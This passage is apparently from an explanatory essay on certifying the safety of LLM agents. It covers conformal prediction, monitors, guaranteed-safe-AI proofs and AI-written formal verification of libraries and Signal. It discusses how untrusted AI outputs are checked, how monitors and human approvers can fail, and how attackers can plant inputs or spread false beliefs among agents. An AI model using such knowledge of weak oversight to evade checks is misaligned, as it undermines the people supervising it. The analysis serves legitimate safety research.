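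The guarantee means that in at least 90% of tasks, the right action is among those kept. If the person then chooses correctly, the robot takes it. A poor LLM makes the robot ask the person more often, which is annoying but safe.

However, the 90% is an average over all tasks. Suppose 5% of tasks involve hot oil. The robot could get all of these wrong and still meet the target, as long as it got 95% of the others right. A spilled drink and a kitchen fire also count as one error each. A designer who cares more about fires has to calibrate separately on the hot-oil tasks, which requires enough examples of them.

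### What the percentages assume

All these figures depend on future runs resembling the recorded ones. If 5% of tasks change to a new kind that the robot always gets wrong, a 90% success rate falls to 85.5%. In general, the rate can fall by as much as the share of cases that has changed. Bensalem and colleagues point to a version of conformal prediction that allows for such a drop, but using it requires knowing how far the data have drifted.

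They also propose contracts in which a small breach of the assumption causes only a small loss in the guarantee. This is plausible for speed or distance. For language, it requires a way to measure how much two plans differ in meaning, and they say nobody has an adequate one.

Standard statistical methods also require independent observations. Each step of a run depends on earlier ones, so a thousand steps from ten runs may provide little more information than ten independent observations. Counting whole runs avoids the problem if the runs don't affect each other. Variation between runs doesn't by itself violate independence, since throws of a die vary and are still independent. Bensalem and colleagues' other reason for doubt, that an LLM can produce different plans from identical instructions, is therefore not a problem by itself.

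Attackers are a bigger problem than drift because they look for the cases where the system fails. A robot that is safe in 99% of ordinary runs may be unsafe every time somebody leaves a certain note on the fridge. A proof is much stronger here because it covers every input the model allows, including malicious ones. When several agents work together, an attacker can also spread false beliefs through messages that each look harmless. Bensalem and colleagues suggest a further layer that traces every instruction back to a verified person, but leave its design open.

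Changing the planner also invalidates the measured probabilities. Bensalem and colleagues accept that the contracts can stay the same after a model update, but testers have to measure every probability again. ProbGuard's chain must also be re-estimated, and the threshold in conformal prediction recalibrated. Even adding the monitor can change the agent's behaviour. If the robot learns to expect a warning when it leaves the kitchen, recordings made before the monitor was added no longer describe how the robot behaves.

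Given these problems, Bensalem and colleagues call their bounds "a principled certification target rather than deployable certificates". ProbGuard and conformal prediction are closer to practical use, especially for a robot that runs a fixed model and does similar jobs in one building. The assumption about attackers fails from the start for an agent that reads email from strangers.

### Guaranteed safe AI

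Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that people can control highly capable AI only through proofs. They reason that finding a proof may take enormous skill, but a short program can check it line by line. People could therefore ask a powerful AI to write a program together with a proof that it is safe, and run the program only if the checker accepts the proof. They wouldn't have to trust the AI or understand how it found the proof.

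*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Dalrymple and colleagues published in 2024, applies this idea to systems that act in the world. The verifier may prove that harm can't happen in the world model, or only that its probability stays below some limit. This limit is also a probability, but unlike ProbGuard's estimate, it follows from a model that experts can inspect and dispute. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple, to develop the approach.

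In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. In his view, the threats that worry people most are too complex to model, and nobody can collect the measurements such a model would need. For example, to prove that nothing made to order by a DNA synthesis machine could start an epidemic, somebody would need to model human cells, immune systems and what customers do with the DNA, and would need reliable data for all of them.

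Defenders of the programme can reply that a model doesn't have to be detailed if it is cautious. The shield for the water tank, for example, needs only rough limits on the flow. A cautious rule for the DNA machine would be to make only sequences from an approved list. A verifier can prove, without modelling any biology, that the machine's software obeys this rule.

This is a good answer for the machine, but it moves the biological questions into the list without settling them. The guarantee is only as good as the list, and biologists have to judge what belongs on it without a proof.

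Cautious models can also rule out useful plans. A shield that allows for any number of brake failures never lets the robot start. No plan that depends on someone's cooperation is safe under the cautious assumption that people may do anything. To get useful plans, the designer has to assume something about how people behave, and the proof then guarantees safety only if that assumption holds. Dickson's objection is therefore strongest where a plan's safety depends on living things or on other people's choices, and weakest where everything that matters happens inside a computer.

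### Millions of lines of proof

Another objection to formal verification used to be the effort it required, since work like the seL4 proof took experts years. Two projects from autumn 2026 show how much this has changed.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) covers 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software with huge numbers of random inputs. Claude wrote the proofs in a collaboration with the company Theorem, and the work took a few weeks. The proofs total 180 million lines, or nearly 1.5 million per library (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*).

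The researchers got most of their specification from existing tests. A random test runs a program on many inputs and checks for crashes. The researchers turned each test into a statement that the program exits normally on every input, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. Claude then had to prove that statement for the compiled program, and the small core of the Rocq proof assistant checked the proof. Claude also found and patched bugs that years of testing had missed.

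According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the no-crash guarantee covers 239 places where a test can call a library, and only inputs under 64 MB. It also assumes a single-threaded program, a fixed amount of memory, and a model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor. A library covered by the guarantee can still compute wrong answers. Claude found no proof for some programs, and Anthropic is publishing their specifications.

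*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind project that proved more than the absence of crashes. A team of AI agents proved security properties of libsignal, the code behind the Signal messaging app. One of these is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of machine-checked proof in Lean. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the security goals and a description of how the processor executes each instruction.

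Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, quotes DeepMind's account of how people and models divided the work in a four-week project to verify Signal. Models helped translate Signal's security goals into formal statements, and human experts reviewed every statement. After writing the proofs, the agents marked about 1% of the code for people to look at again. The researchers found no new vulnerabilities in the parts they examined. When they ran the system on older versions with known flaws, it found the flaws and showed that those versions could not pass verification.

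*DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* reports that the proof does not cover group chats, the phone apps, key generation, or side-channel attacks, in which an eavesdropper learns secrets from clues such as how long a computation takes.

Untrusted AI systems wrote proofs that no person could read in full, and small checkers accepted them, so Tegmark and Omohundro were right about this part of their argument.

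### Where exact models come from

Both projects worked on compiled programs instead of source code, so the proof doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. The model of the world is also precise, because a processor's manual specifies what each instruction does. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a proof of the same general kind for x86, an instruction set that most desktop computers use and that is harder to model than RISC-V.

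Even so, bugs turn up just outside the model. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes random testing of a verified version of zlib, a compression library. The testing found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting software the program needs to run. Cody Gunton describes a similar case in SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that a program ran correctly. A team had verified its core components in Lean, but later work found gaps the verification did not cover.

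Formal models are less reliable when an LLM writes them from its reading of the code. Tolmach and Klaus cite a benchmark in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a widely used database whose servers use an algorithm called Raft to stay in agreement. Claude returned essentially the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across the leading LLMs in that benchmark, the formal models scored nearly 100% on syntax and about 46% on matching the real system.

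That result is a warning for guaranteed safe AI. Anyone can read a database's code, run it and compare its behaviour with the model. A hospital ward or a market has no code, and running an experiment may be slow, expensive or unethical. If AI systems often get the easier kind of model wrong, people have little reason to trust them with the harder kind unless the model can be checked some other way.

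Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about proofs but wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead say which properties of which program have been proved, and what the proof assumes. He also argues that correctness gets harder to define the closer software is to its users. A database has a precise job, whereas a screen layout depends on taste and on what people ask for.

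### What cheap proofs do for an agent

Proofs that take little work to produce can remove some of the assumptions behind a plan verifier, such as Soteria's assumption that every tool obeys its contract. With methods like Anthropic's and DeepMind's, the airline could try to prove that the cancellation tool's code obeys its contract, for example that it never changes any reservation except the one named in the call. It could also try to prove that the monitor is correct instead of assuming it.

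Specifications may be harder to obtain. "Does not crash" applies to almost any program, and Anthropic had existing tests to start from. DeepMind could use security goals that cryptographers had already worked out. An airline's cancellation policy has no comparable earlier work to build on, so somebody would have to write the policy as formulas and review them before anyone could run a prover.

The airline would also still depend on people. A formula can require a supervisor to approve a large refund, and the verifier can prove that the agent waits for the approval, but not that the supervisor reads the request. People can be very inattentive in this role, as Anthropic's testers were when approving commands for a coding agent. The airline could measure how often its supervisors catch a bad refund and use that rate as a probability, but it would have to repeat the measurement whenever the staff,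 the workload or the agent changed.

A calculation shows roughly how much a proof improves safety in such a system. Suppose a run is safe only if three layers all hold, and each holds 99% of the time given that the ones before it did. If engineers prove that one layer never fails, the chance of a safe run rises from 97.0% to 98.0%. Any further gain has to come from the other two layers, which depend on sensors and people.
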